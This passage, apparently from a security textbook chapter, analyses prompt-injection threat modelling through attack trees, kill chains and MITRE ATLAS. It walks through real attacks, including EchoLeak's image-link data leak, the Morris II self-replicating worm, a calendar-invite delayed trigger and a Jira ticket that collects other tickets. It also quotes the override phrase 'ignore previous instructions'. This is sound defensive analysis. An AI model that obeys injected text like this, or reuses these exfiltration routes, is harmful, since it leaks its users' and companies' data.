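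These percentages can't be used directly as leaf values. Nasr and colleagues let their attacks use a lot of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. Their figures are therefore closer to the injection leaf's value after many attempts than to its value for a single ticket. They also warn against comparing the defences, because they tested each one with the test from its own paper. In the detector tests, the attacker could see the detector's confidence score, which the shop would not reveal. The shop's attacker would still get some feedback, because the assistant replies to the ticket's sender.

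This criticism applies less to some of the later tests. According to VentureBeat, the coding test for Opus 4.8 used an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan, which succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. For its browser test, Anthropic had professional testers attack the model in 129 web environments kept out of training.

### Why a benchmark rate may not fit a deployment

Even a demanding test measures a particular model doing a particular job, and the ranking of two models can reverse when the job changes. Sonnet 5 was about three times as vulnerable as Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but in the browser test without safeguards, Anthropic found that attackers succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 3.70% against Opus 5. Results also depend on settings such as extended thinking, which raised attackers' success rate in the browser test from 17.8% to 31.5% for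 Opus 4.8 but slightly lowered it for Opus 5.

The software around a model can affect an attack's chance of success more than the choice of model does. On its page about defences for browser agents, Anthropic compares four older models against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Without safeguards, between 8.0% and 13.8% of attacks succeeded. An earlier set of safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, but an improved set reduced the rates for all four models to between 1.4% and 2.4%. The lower figures may not apply to a company that calls the same model through its own software, because that software may lack those safeguards.

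An attack that never succeeded in testing may still have a likelihood above zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the Opus 5 browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in 20. An analyst who entered 0 at the leaf would also make the root 0, whatever permissions the agent has.

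Benchmarks also define success differently. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where agents handle tasks such as email, banking and travel bookings. An attack counts as a success only if the agent carries out the attacker's action, such as sending a particular email. A success rate from such a test already includes some of what the shop's tree puts in *a1* and *a2*, so using it for *i* and then multiplying by 0.9 and 0.8 could count the same obstacle twice.

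Hofer and colleagues also tested whether injections refined by an automated search work on other models and tasks. Injections refined on small open models did not work on GPT-5, but injections refined on a range of tasks worked on new tasks on the same model. The search succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and about 5% of the time against GPT-5. The paper also reports a 30% success rate against GPT-5 within four attempts. The two GPT-5 figures must count attempts differently, since four attempts at 5% could succeed on at most 20% of the tasks.

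An attacker who knows which commercial model the shop's assistant uses could therefore practise on that model elsewhere, and the shop might see only one ticket after hundreds of attempts. The best source for the injection leaf's likelihood is a test of the shop's own assistant, with its own tools and safeguards, by people who know how its defences work.

### Borrowing scores from known vulnerabilities

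An analyst could borrow a number from a similar flaw in ordinary software for steps that nobody has measured. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, try this on a healthcare assistant that answers patients and clinicians, retrieves health records and coordinates outside tools. Their attack–defence trees are attack trees that also show countermeasures beside the steps they hinder. The assistant is a representative design, and the scores do not come from attacks on a running system.

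There are three trees, one each for interference in medical procedures, leaks of health records and loss of access to the records. Every path is a SAND of preconditions followed by an execution step. In the prompt-injection path, the attacker first gains control over what reaches the model and then delivers the injection.

The leaf scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi find a comparable entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and copy its ratings, or adapt those of a similar flaw if nothing matches. The exploitability of a step is

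*E* = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The factors represent how close the attacker must get (attack vector), whether the attack needs special conditions (attack complexity), what privileges it requires and whether a user must do something. CVSS gives each rating a fixed weight. A flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit easily, with no account and no help from a user, gets 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89, the highest possible value.

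The scores combine by MATRA's rule, which takes the highest score at an OR node and the lowest at an AND or SAND node. Nagaraja and Bahsi also rate a path's execution step as low complexity if most of the path's preconditions have low complexity, and as high complexity otherwise. They add impact only at the root, so that they don't count the same damage repeatedly on a path with many steps.

For prompt injection, the attacker has five alternative preconditions:

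- hijacking a user's computer (3.89)
- hijacking a user's account (2.84)
- being a malicious user (2.84)
- intercepting the web session (2.22)
- stealing a session key (2.07)

The highest is 3.89. Four of the five have low complexity, so the injection and the path also score 3.89. Adding an impact of 3.60 and rounding up gives a final score of 7.5 out of 10.

Nagaraja and Bahsi then compare four portfolios of defences on this path and on another path, where the attacker manipulates the orchestrator (the software that sequences the assistant's tasks). Each defence changes one or more CVSS ratings. For example, role-based access control raises the privileges a malicious user needs. Each defence also has a cost level from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

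| Defences | Injection: exploitability | Final score | Cost | Orchestrator: exploitability | Final score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Major preconditions only | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| All preconditions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Execution step only | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Both stages | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

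Protecting users' computers alone does little against injection, because the attacker can hijack an account instead. Hardening all five preconditions does more. Cleaning and separating the model's inputs costs less and provides part of the same benefit. For the orchestrator, protecting the execution step does as much as hardening every precondition and may cost less.

The injection result depends on a questionable requirement in the tree, that the attacker take control of the prompt channel before either direct or indirect injection. An indirect attacker can plant a malicious instruction in a medical reference page without hijacking a user or intercepting a session, and better logins and encrypted connections would not prevent this. The portfolio that hardens all the preconditions may therefore protect the assistant much less than its score suggests.

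### Severity scores, ratings and probabilities

Nagaraja and Bahsi give direct and indirect prompt injection the same exploitability score, 3.89, without reference to the model. This score is not a probability, and dividing it by the maximum would not make it one. Measured single-attempt success rates range from 0.2% for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark to 17.8% for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, but this method would give both the same score. It also doesn't account for the number of attempts.

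A single multiplier also cannot describe a defence's effect against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat separate, delimited input channels as raising attack complexity from low to high, which multiplies exploitability by 0.44/0.77, or about 0.57. Against spotlighting, which works on a related principle, Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% with fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones.

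Taking the lowest score along a path can also overstate the path's likelihood and hide the benefit of a fix. If the shop's analyst applied the highest-and-lowest rule to the invented probabilities, route B would score 0.4, although its three uncertain steps have a combined probability of only 0.10. The root for one ticket would be 0.10, the value of the injection leaf, both before and after the developers restricted look-ups. Under the probability rules, that restriction cuts the risk by 82%.

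Nagaraja and Bahsi see an advantage in this behaviour because it stops a team from adding redundant controls that do not lower the score. In their injection case, adding human approval to the hardened preconditions does not change the score, though they still recommend it as a safeguard for high-impact actions. But if the two controls fail independently, an attacker has to beat both, and the score does not reflect that. Nagaraja and Bahsi also leave logging, alerts and frequent key changes out of the calculation because these measures do not make a single exploit harder.

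They acknowledge that the scores lack resolution. Thirteen of the 15 main branches in the three trees score exactly 7.5. They advise using the scores for ranking and comparison, which is reasonable before anyone has built the system, especially since borrowed ratings at least leave a record of why each leaf has its score.

Coarse ratings such as MATRA's are just as blunt but look less precise. Suppose the shop's analyst calls anything below 0.2 low, anything above 0.6 high and the rest moderate. The root is high with 20 tickets. It stays high if the developers halve the injection rate but drops to moderate if they restrict look-ups. The ratings rank the two fixes in the same order as the probabilities do, without implying three-decimal precision. But they exaggerate route B, which counts as moderate because each of its steps is moderate.

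Probabilities are most useful for finding which estimate a decision depends on. With 20 tickets, restricting look-ups beats halving the injection rate as long as the chance that route B is open stays below about 0.64. The analyst estimated that chance at 0.10, but all three steps of route B are open in the shop's current setup, so an engineer who checked the settings would raise that estimate to nearly 1. Restricting look-ups alone would then leave the root probability at about 0.88, compared with 0.64 for halving the injection rate.

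## Kill chains and the stages of a prompt-injection attack

An attack tree shows the different ways to cause a harm, while a kill chain follows one attack from its first step to its last. An analyst can turn each of the shop's two attack paths into a kill chain by writing out its steps in order. The chain leaves out the alternatives, but when an alarm goes off, a defender can use it to work out what must already have happened and what the attacker will probably try next.

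### The Lockheed Martin kill chain

The term comes from the US military, whose doctrine divides an attack on a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied the idea to attacks on computer networks. They worked for the defence company Lockheed Martin and were concerned with well-funded groups that try to get into the same networks for years. Their chain has seven phases:

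1. Reconnaissance: the attacker picks targets and researches them, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker hides malicious code in something deliverable, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, either through a software flaw or because a user falls for a trick.
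5. Installation: the code leaves behind a program that keeps access open.
6. Command and control: that program contacts the attacker's server and takes orders from it.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals data, does other damage or moves on to more machines.

Because the phases follow a fixed order, investigators who discover an installed program know that delivery and exploitation succeeded and can look for traces of both. Hutchins and colleagues also use a table to match each phase with six things a defender can do: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy. During exploitation, for instance, monitoring software can detect the malicious code, and a patch denies it the flaw it relies on. Empty cells show where the defender has nothing in place.

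Some of these phases do not fit prompt injection well. The shop's attacker does not need to install a program or exploit a flaw in the ticket software, because that software delivers the attacker's text to the model as part of its normal operation.

### The promptware kill chain

Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, adapted the model to AI applications. (Schneier also wrote the 1999 article on attack trees.) They define promptware as input that exploits a language model to cause malicious activity with the application's permissions. Their chain also has seven stages, several of which share their names with tactics in MITRE's catalogues:

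1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's input through direct or indirect injection.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse, which the paper equates with jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the model finds out, on the attacker's behalf, which files, tools and data stores it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text stays somewhere the model will read it again.
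5. Command and control: the application keeps fetching new instructions from a place the attacker controls.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other applications, users or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, moves money, runs code or causes some other harm.

Reconnaissance comes after access because it uses the victim's model. An attacker who plants text on a public web page may not know which application will read it. Once the text is in the input, the model can examine its own context and tools and use what it finds to choose the next step. Attackers still do ordinary research beforehand, but that research is not a stage in this chain. Attackers who write the text for one application they already understand can skip reconnaissance.

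Injected text can persist in a mailbox or document store, where it takes effect only when a search retrieves it, so the attacker depends on the user asking about something relevant. It can also persist in an assistant's long-term memory, where it enters every later conversation. In October 2024, the ChatGPT ZombAI demonstration used a web page to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. The instruction was to check a page on the code-hosting site GitHub for new orders, which gave the attacker command and control.

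That stage requires persistence and an application that can fetch untrusted content from the internet. Few of the other stages depend on each other so strictly. An attack can move laterally or reach its objective without persistence, and it needs no jailbreak if the model would carry out the request anyway. Only initial access and an action on objective are essential. The chain is therefore closer to the small graphs of Jhawar and colleagues than to a fixed sequence of seven stages.

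A successful prompt injection can also start a conventional attack. If the attacker gets the application to run code, that code can install ordinary malware or attack the cloud account behind the application. In demonstrations against Anthropic's computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin, conventional malware took over from the prompt injection and set up its own command and control. Nassi and colleagues leave this later activity out of the promptware chain because it no longer runs through prompts.

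### EchoLeak, a short chain

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats and adding relevant passages to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material just by sending an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public information. It had four steps:

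1. The outsider emails an employee. The instructions in the email appear to address the human reader and never mention AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier lets them through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email alongside internal documents. The email covers many office topics, which makes it relevant to more questions.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts the most sensitive information in its input into the web address of an image. Copilot removes outside links from its answers, but its filter misses an alternative way of writing them.
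4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. Copilot's page accepts images only from approved addresses, but one of these belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that will fetch content from any other address. The service passes the request, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker's server.

Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before the details came out in June, and reported no attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

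Nassi and colleagues count four stages in EchoLeak: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence and an action on objective. Two of these are debatable, including persistence. The email does stay in the mailbox and could cause further leaks, but the first leak happens the first time Copilot reads it, so that leak doesn't require the email to remain there afterwards.

The entry for privilege escalation is "auto RAG mix", apparently because Copilot automatically mixes the outsider's email with internal documents. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a classification of injection techniques, treats this mixing as a delivery channel instead. Without the two disputed stages, EchoLeak is an injection followed by a leak. Ravia likens Copilot to a privileged program working for an unprivileged one, which makes it another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

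### Morris II, a chain that spreads

A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built one for AI email assistants and named it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It relies on a prompt that makes the model reproduce it:

*G*(*w* ‖ *x* ‖ *y*) → payload ‖ *x*

Here *G* is the model, *x* is the attacker's prompt, *w* and *y* are the text around it, and ‖ joins pieces of text. The output contains harmful content, the payload, followed by a copy of *x*. If the application sends this output to someone else's assistant, the copy becomes the next injection.

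Cohen and colleagues tested two ways of spreading the prompt. In one, an assistant stores the attacker's email in the database it searches when drafting replies. The stored email has no effect until a new email arrives and the search retrieves the stored one. The model then writes a reply that contains private data and a copy of the prompt, and the recipient's assistant stores that reply in turn. In the other, the attacker hides the prompt in an image, and the model's output causes the application to forward the message immediately.

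Nassi and colleagues count five stages in Morris II, all except reconnaissance and command-and-control. The database version needs persistence because its prompt can spread only after a search retrieves it, while the image version spreads on arrival. Keeping suspicious emails out of the database would therefore stop only the database version.

Cohen and colleagues ran the worm on virtual machines, against an email application they had written, using their own emails, and never released it. They tested older models (Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA), so the results don't show how vulnerable current assistants are. Later papers, including *AgentWorm* (2026) and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), report worms that spread through existing agent platforms.

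### Is jailbreaking a form of privilege escalation?

In an operating system, privilege escalation means gaining permissions the system had withheld. Nassi and colleagues use "privilege" differently, to describe whether a model will do things it was trained to refuse. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in an essay also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*, compare jailbreaking a model to moving from a standard user account to an administrator account.

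The comparison works poorly for an agent with tools. A customer who jailbreaks the shop's assistant may be able to make more use of the permissions its tools and cloud role already have, but gains no new ones. Route A may not even require a jailbreak, because looking up records and answering customers are the assistant's ordinary work.

Route B does contain a privilege escalation in the usual sense. When the pipeline accepts the stolen token, the attacker gains control of a job that runs under the production-admin role. In the promptware chain, this step would probably count as lateral movement.

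The term is defensible if only results matter, since a jailbreak makes a harmful action available to the attacker when the model's refusal is all that prevents it. But a refusal may hold against one wording and fail against another, whereas the result of a working permission check doesn't depend on how the request is worded. The remedies also differ, because developers can train a model to refuse more reliably but have to change the software or its settings to remove a permission.

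*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) divides privilege escalation into alignment bypass, which overcomes the model's refusal, and capability abuse, which directs an agent to use permissions it already has, without having to overcome a refusal. It classes EchoLeak mainly as capability abuse because Copilot already had access to everything it leaked.

Some attacks get past a restriction in the software, and neither type describes them well. In a 2025 demonstration called *Invitation Is All You Need*, a calendar invitation contained instructions for Google's assistant to wait for an ordinary remark from the user, such as "thanks". The assistant then opened Zoom and streamed the user's camera. Nassi and colleagues describe such delays as a way around limits on what an application may do while untrusted content is in its input. McHugh classes the technique as alignment bypass. But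 when it gets past a software limit, the attacker gains a tool that the application had withheld, which is closer to privilege escalation in the ordinary sense than most jailbreaks are.

### Thirty-six cases

Nassi and colleagues applied their chain to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They ran no experiments of their own. For each case, they recorded the technique used at every stage and left a dash where they found none. A case's coverage is the number of stages with a recorded technique.

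| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |

The paper's abstract gives a total of at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, but its introduction gives at least 15. The case table supports a total of 22, seven from 2024 and 15 from the last period, so the introduction's figure may cover only the last period.

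Nassi and colleagues describe a steady increase in coverage, but most of the rise in the average came between 2023 and 2024, and 2023 has only three cases. Morris II reached five stages in March 2024, and no later case in the table has more. The share of cases with five stages was 25% in 2024 and 29% in the last period.

Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers. One exception is the Freysa incident of November 2024, in which someone persuaded an AI agent to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency on the 482nd attempt. Twelve of the cases come from Johann Rehberger, and three of the nine five-stage attacks come from Nassi's work with other colleagues. The table is a good record of what researchers have done, but it can't show how often criminals do the same.

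The totals also depend heavily on what counts as privilege escalation, which has an entry in 33 of the cases. Ten of these entries are "instruction override", in which the text tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. That is hard to distinguish from the injection itself. An earlier version of the paper, with only five stages, uses "ignore previous instructions" as an example of both prompt injection and jailbreaking. Without the privilege-escalation column, only nine cases would have four or more stages.

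The entries for single stages are more informative than the totals:

| Stage | Cases in 2023 (of 3) | Cases since 2024 (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 3 | 33 |
| Privilege escalation | 2 | 31 |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0 | 17 |
| Command and control | 0 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 0 | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 3 | 33 |

About half the attacks since 2024 leave text where an application will read it again, and a third spread beyond the place where they began. The first figure depends on how persistence is coded, since nine of the 17 cases involve text that stays in a mailbox, document or similar store until a search finds it. The other eight include implants in an assistant's memory, which are a more serious cleanup problem.

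### Does breaking one link stop the attack?

Hutchins and colleagues claim that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". Schneier and colleagues apply the same reasoning to promptware. They assume that an injection will succeed, so they advise breaking the chain at a later stage. The argument has three premises:

1. The attack reaches its objective only if every stage succeeds.
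2. The defender can reliably block at least one stage.
3. The attacker has no other way of achieving what the blocked stage would have achieved.

If all three are true, one block stops the attack.

The premise that every stage must succeed is false for the promptware chain as a whole. A perfect defence against persistence would not affect the 19 cases without it, and a perfect defence against command and control would affect only two of the 36. An attack may also use a stage without needing it for every harm it causes. For example, filtering the copied prompt out of Morris II's outgoing emails would stop the worm from spreading, but the first victim's private data might still go out in the reply.

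The argument holds for the steps that a particular attack needs. Blocking any one of them stops the attack, as with the children of an AND node. In EchoLeak, preventing the browser from contacting the attacker's server would have kept the data inside the company, even after the model had obeyed the email.

The intruders that Hutchins and colleagues studied worked partly by hand, which gave defenders a chance to detect one phase and respond before the next. EchoLeak goes from retrieving the email to leaking the data within a single Copilot answer, so an alert to the security team would probably arrive too late. This speed undermines detection much more than it undermines prevention, because an automatic block doesn't need any warning.

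Finding a reliable block is harder. Microsoft had an input classifier, a link filter and a list of approved image addresses, and EchoLeak got past all of them. Nassi and colleagues review 21 classes of defence and count only two as outright prevention: separating instructions from data, and running the agent's actions in a sandbox. They judge that both severely limit what the application can do. A third class, fixed policies on what the agent may do, can also prevent attacks if the policies are strict enough.

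Reddy and Gujral judge that a strict policy on image addresses would have stopped EchoLeak's final step, but they didn't test this. The policy would have to exclude every service that forwards requests to other addresses, because Microsoft's list shows that approving even one is enough to defeat it.

Attackers also look for substitutes. Aim's researchers first got around the image policy through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but this required the victim to accept an invitation. They then found a way through Teams that did not. An analyst who had drawn only the chain for the shop's route A would think that restricting look-ups made the records safe, and would miss route B. An attack tree is better for checking whether the attacker has another route.

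Hutchins and colleagues expect attackers to change their methods, but they argue that changing everything at once takes a lot of work. In their example, an attacker returns three months later with new packaging and delivery but the same exploit, and the defenders, who discovered that exploit the first time, stop the attack again. In prompt injection, the wording is the easiest part to replace, as the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues showed. A new route for sending data out of the system is harder to find. Aim's researchers had to search through Microsoft's approved addresses for one they could use, so blocking a route protects a defender for longer than learning to recognise a particular email.

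## Writing an attack path in the style of MITRE ATLAS

A kill chain divides an attack into stages, but analysts still describe each step in their own words. If one team writes "data theft" and another writes "tool misuse" for the same kind of event, their reports are hard to compare. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes catalogues of attacker behaviour that give analysts a common vocabulary. ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) covers attacks on AI.

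### What the ATLAS catalogue contains

A tactic is the purpose of a step, such as Credential Access. A technique is the way the attacker carries out the step, such as reading passwords from an agent's configuration. Many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. For example, indirect prompt injection is a sub-technique of LLM Prompt Injection. ATLAS also has mitigations, linked to the techniques they hinder, and case studies, which describe particular attacks step by step.

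The July 2026 release of the ATLAS data (MITRE, 2026) lists 16 tactics and links 14 of them to ATT&CK tactics. The exceptions are AI Model Access, which covers any way of getting to use or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a substitute model to practise attacks on.

An attack need not follow the order in which ATLAS lists its tactics. MathGPT was a public application that used GPT-3 to write Python code for maths problems and then ran the code. In the ATLAS record of an attack on it, the attacker's trial injections count as Execution and come before Initial Access. A technique can also serve more than one tactic. AI Agent Tool Invocation counts as Execution in the MathGPT case, where it made the application run code, but as Privilege Escalation in a ChatGPT case, where a web page caused one plugin to call another.

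Each technique also has a maturity label, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines by the evidence for its use:

- Feasible: it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a test attack or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The label describes the technique in general, not the analyst's own system. A broad technique can have a higher label than some of its sub-techniques. For example, searching open technical databases is Demonstrated, but two of its three sub-techniques, searching journals and searching technical blogs, are only Feasible. An analyst should therefore look up the most specific entry that fits.

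### The additions for agents

According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the framework began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, well before agents with tools became common. In autumn 2025, MITRE worked with the security firm Zenity to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, finding out which tools it has, collecting data or credentials through it, and using one of its tools to send data out. An update in early 2026 added the misuse of AI services' APIs.

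MITRE counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the autumn 2025 version of ATLAS. It added a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, in late October 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. CyberDefenders counts 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, also gives 57, along with 35 mitigations and 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques.

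ATT&CK is much larger than ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business systems in version 20, released in October 2026. That version also adds techniques that involve AI, so the two catalogues now overlap somewhat. An attack that starts with a prompt injection and ends in a cloud account usually needs labels from both.

The catalogues also change at different times. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes how ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into new ones, while the July release of ATLAS still has Defense Evasion. A narrative that mixes the catalogues should therefore record the version of each.

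### What to write down for each step

An ATLAS case study gives each step a description, a tactic, a technique and a link to the step that follows. A defender planning changes to a system needs more detail than that. A fuller narrative records seven things for every step:

1. What the attacker already holds, such as a place in the model's input, a credential or a running program.
2. The action the attacker takes, or gets the application to take.
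3. The tactic and technique.
4. The permission or flaw that allows the action.
5. What the attacker gains.
6. The evidence for the step.
7. Where a defender could have seen or stopped it.

The analyst can start with the foothold and the harm, fill in the actions between them, and then check that the attacker has already gained whatever each step requires. If a step needs a token that no earlier step supplied, the narrative has a gap. Audinot and colleagues use before-and-after descriptions of the goals in an attack tree for the same purpose.

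Choosing the technique last is safer, because an analyst who starts by picking entries from the catalogue can end up with a plausible sequence of technique names without knowing which permission connects them.

The quality of the evidence varies from step to step, so each step needs a mark. A step is observed if logs or other traces show that an attacker took it, demonstrated if testers made it work, and supposed if the analyst infers it from settings or similar cases. These marks apply to the system in the narrative, so a step in the shop may be only supposed even if ATLAS lists the technique as Realized.

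The MathGPT case shows why the marks matter. The tester got the application to run code that revealed its GPT-3 key, so that step is demonstrated. In the next step of MITRE's record, the tester could have used the key to exhaust the application's budget. MITRE gives this step a tactic, a technique and a place in the sequence, like the others, and only the words "could have" show that it didn't happen. A reader who copied only the labels would lose the distinction.

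### A support ticket that collects other tickets

ATLAS case AML.CS0039 closely resembles the shop's route A. Companies use Atlassian's Jira Service Management to handle support tickets, and Atlassian offers an MCP server that lets AI applications work with those tickets. The security company Cato Networks (2025) demonstrated an attack on this setup. PromptRiskDB's *Living Off AI* reproduces the ATLAS record, which has eight steps. The list below merges some of these steps and adds the permissions and possible controls.

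1. Reconnaissance. The researchers begin with public information. They read about Atlassian's server and use a search engine to find organisations with public support portals. This gives them a list of possible targets, but it remains supposed that any of those organisations has connected an AI assistant. A defender can do little here, because customers need to be able to find the portal.
2. Resource Development and Initial Access. The researchers write a ticket containing instructions for a model and submit it. The portal accepts tickets from outsiders, so their text is now in the company's queue. This step and the remaining ones are demonstrated. A filter on incoming tickets might catch familiar wording.
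3. Execution, by indirect prompt injection. A support engineer asks the model Claude Sonnet to help resolve the ticket. The model reads the ticket and follows the instructions. The researchers can now influence which tools it calls. A log that connects each tool call to the text the model had just read would help an investigator here.
4. Privilege Escalation, by AI Agent Tool Invocation. The model calls Atlassian's tools, which work with the engineer's access. The researchers, who could previously see only their own ticket, can now reach internal information. Limiting the tools to the current ticket would stop the attack at this point.
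5. Collection, by taking data from the agent's tools. A tool gathers the details of other tickets, which the engineer is allowed to read. A sudden run of reads on unrelated tickets would be visible in the logs.
6. Exfiltration, through another tool call. The model posts the collected details as a reply to the researchers' ticket, and the portal shows them the reply. Requiring the engineer to approve the text before posting would give someone a chance to notice.

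The researchers never connected to Atlassian's server themselves. The engineer acted as their proxy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. The attack is another case of the confused deputy, and no permission check had to fail for it to work. Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, sets the attack beside Atlassian's description of the server, in which the company promises to keep data secure and within permissions. Until the reply, the data did stay within the permissions of the engineer, rather than those of the customer.

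Privilege Escalation is therefore a more natural label here than for most jailbreaks. An outsider was able to use access that the company had withheld from outsiders, although the engineer's account gained no new privileges.

This also affects which mitigations would work. MITRE recommends that an agent acting for a user have no permissions the user lacks. The assistant could follow this rule and still leak the tickets. Another MITRE mitigation restricts tool calls once untrusted data enters the model's input, which addresses the problem directly. But a support desk works almost entirely on text from outsiders, so the restriction would nearly always apply. A practical version would let the assistant read and summarise the current ticket freely, and require confirmation before it opened other tickets or posted anything.

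### The shop's route B as a narrative

Route B runs from the ticket through the script tool to the build pipeline. It needs ATLAS labels for the model and ATT&CK labels for the cloud. Every step is an assumption, because nobody has tested the shop's assistant, but the reasons for assuming each step differ.

1. Execution, by indirect prompt injection (ATLAS). The attacker can send a ticket, as any customer can. The assistant reads it as part of its job, with no dependable separation between the ticket and the shop's instructions. The attacker gains influence over the model's tool requests. The step is supposed from results on other models. A test with harmless instructions would turn it into a demonstrated step or give grounds for removing it.
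2. Execution, by AI Agent Tool Invocation (ATLAS). The model asks the script tool to run a program of the attacker's choosing. The tool runs whatever the model writes, on any ticket. The attacker now has a program running in the container under its cloud role. The step is supposed from the tool's design, with MathGPT as a precedent. The shop could disable the tool for customer tickets or offer a fixed set of scripts.
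3. Credential Access, from a cloud secrets management store (ATT&CK). The program reads the pipeline token. The container's role has permission to read the secrets store, although answering tickets doesn't require it. The attacker gains the token and, incidentally, the database password. An engineer can confirm this step by reading the role's permissions. The store's access log would show the read, and removing the permission would prevent it.
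4. Lateral Movement, by using an application access token (ATT&CK). The program presents the token to the pipeline, which accepts it from anywhere in the cloud account. The attacker gains control of a job in the production network, under the production-admin role. The step is supposed from the pipeline's settings. A request from the support container should look strange in the pipeline's log, because that container never has a reason to start a build. The pipeline could refuse requests from it.
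5. Collection, from a database (ATT&CK). The job reads the customer records. It is inside the production network, and its role has the access it needs. The attacker gains a copy of the records inside the job. A narrower role would prevent the read, and an alert on unusually large queries might reveal it.
6. Exfiltration, over a web service (ATT&CK). The job uploads the copy to an outside site. The pipeline allows its jobs to reach the internet, so the records leave the company. A short list of permitted destinations would block most such uploads, provided that none of those destinations also accepts files from strangers.

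The tree had four leaves for this route, and the narrative has six steps. The leaf *b1*, "the script tool reads the pipeline token", combined two actions with different causes. The attacker can run a program because of the tool's design, and that program can read the store because of the role's permissions. Different teams may own the tool and the permissions, and either could block the path on its own.

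The database password belongs in the narrative even though the attacker can't use it from the container. By step 5 the attacker has a job inside the production network, where the password would work. If the attacker kept the password, narrowing the production-admin role would not protect the records.

### Attack Flow

A numbered narrative becomes awkward when a path branches. *Attack Flow v2.2.7* (2022), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, introduces Attack Flow, a language for describing how attackers combine and sequence techniques. It represents the steps as a diagram that software can read.

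An action block stands for a step and usually has a technique attached. A condition block contains a statement about the system, with one arrow to follow if it is true and another if it is false. An operator block joins several arrows with AND or OR, which work as they do in an attack tree.

The shop's flow starts with the injection and splits into routes A and B. On route B, a condition block after the token theft would read "the pipeline accepts this token from the container". Its true arrow leads to the production job, and its false arrow ends the route. An OR block then joins the two routes before the loss of the records. The diagram contains much of the same logic as the attack tree, but it runs forwards from the foothold, so it is easier to compare with the timestamps in a log.

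Version 4 came out in July 2026. Cunningham and Robbins (2026), in *Attack Flow*, describe several additions:

- A language model can draft a flow from a PDF, a web page or plain text.
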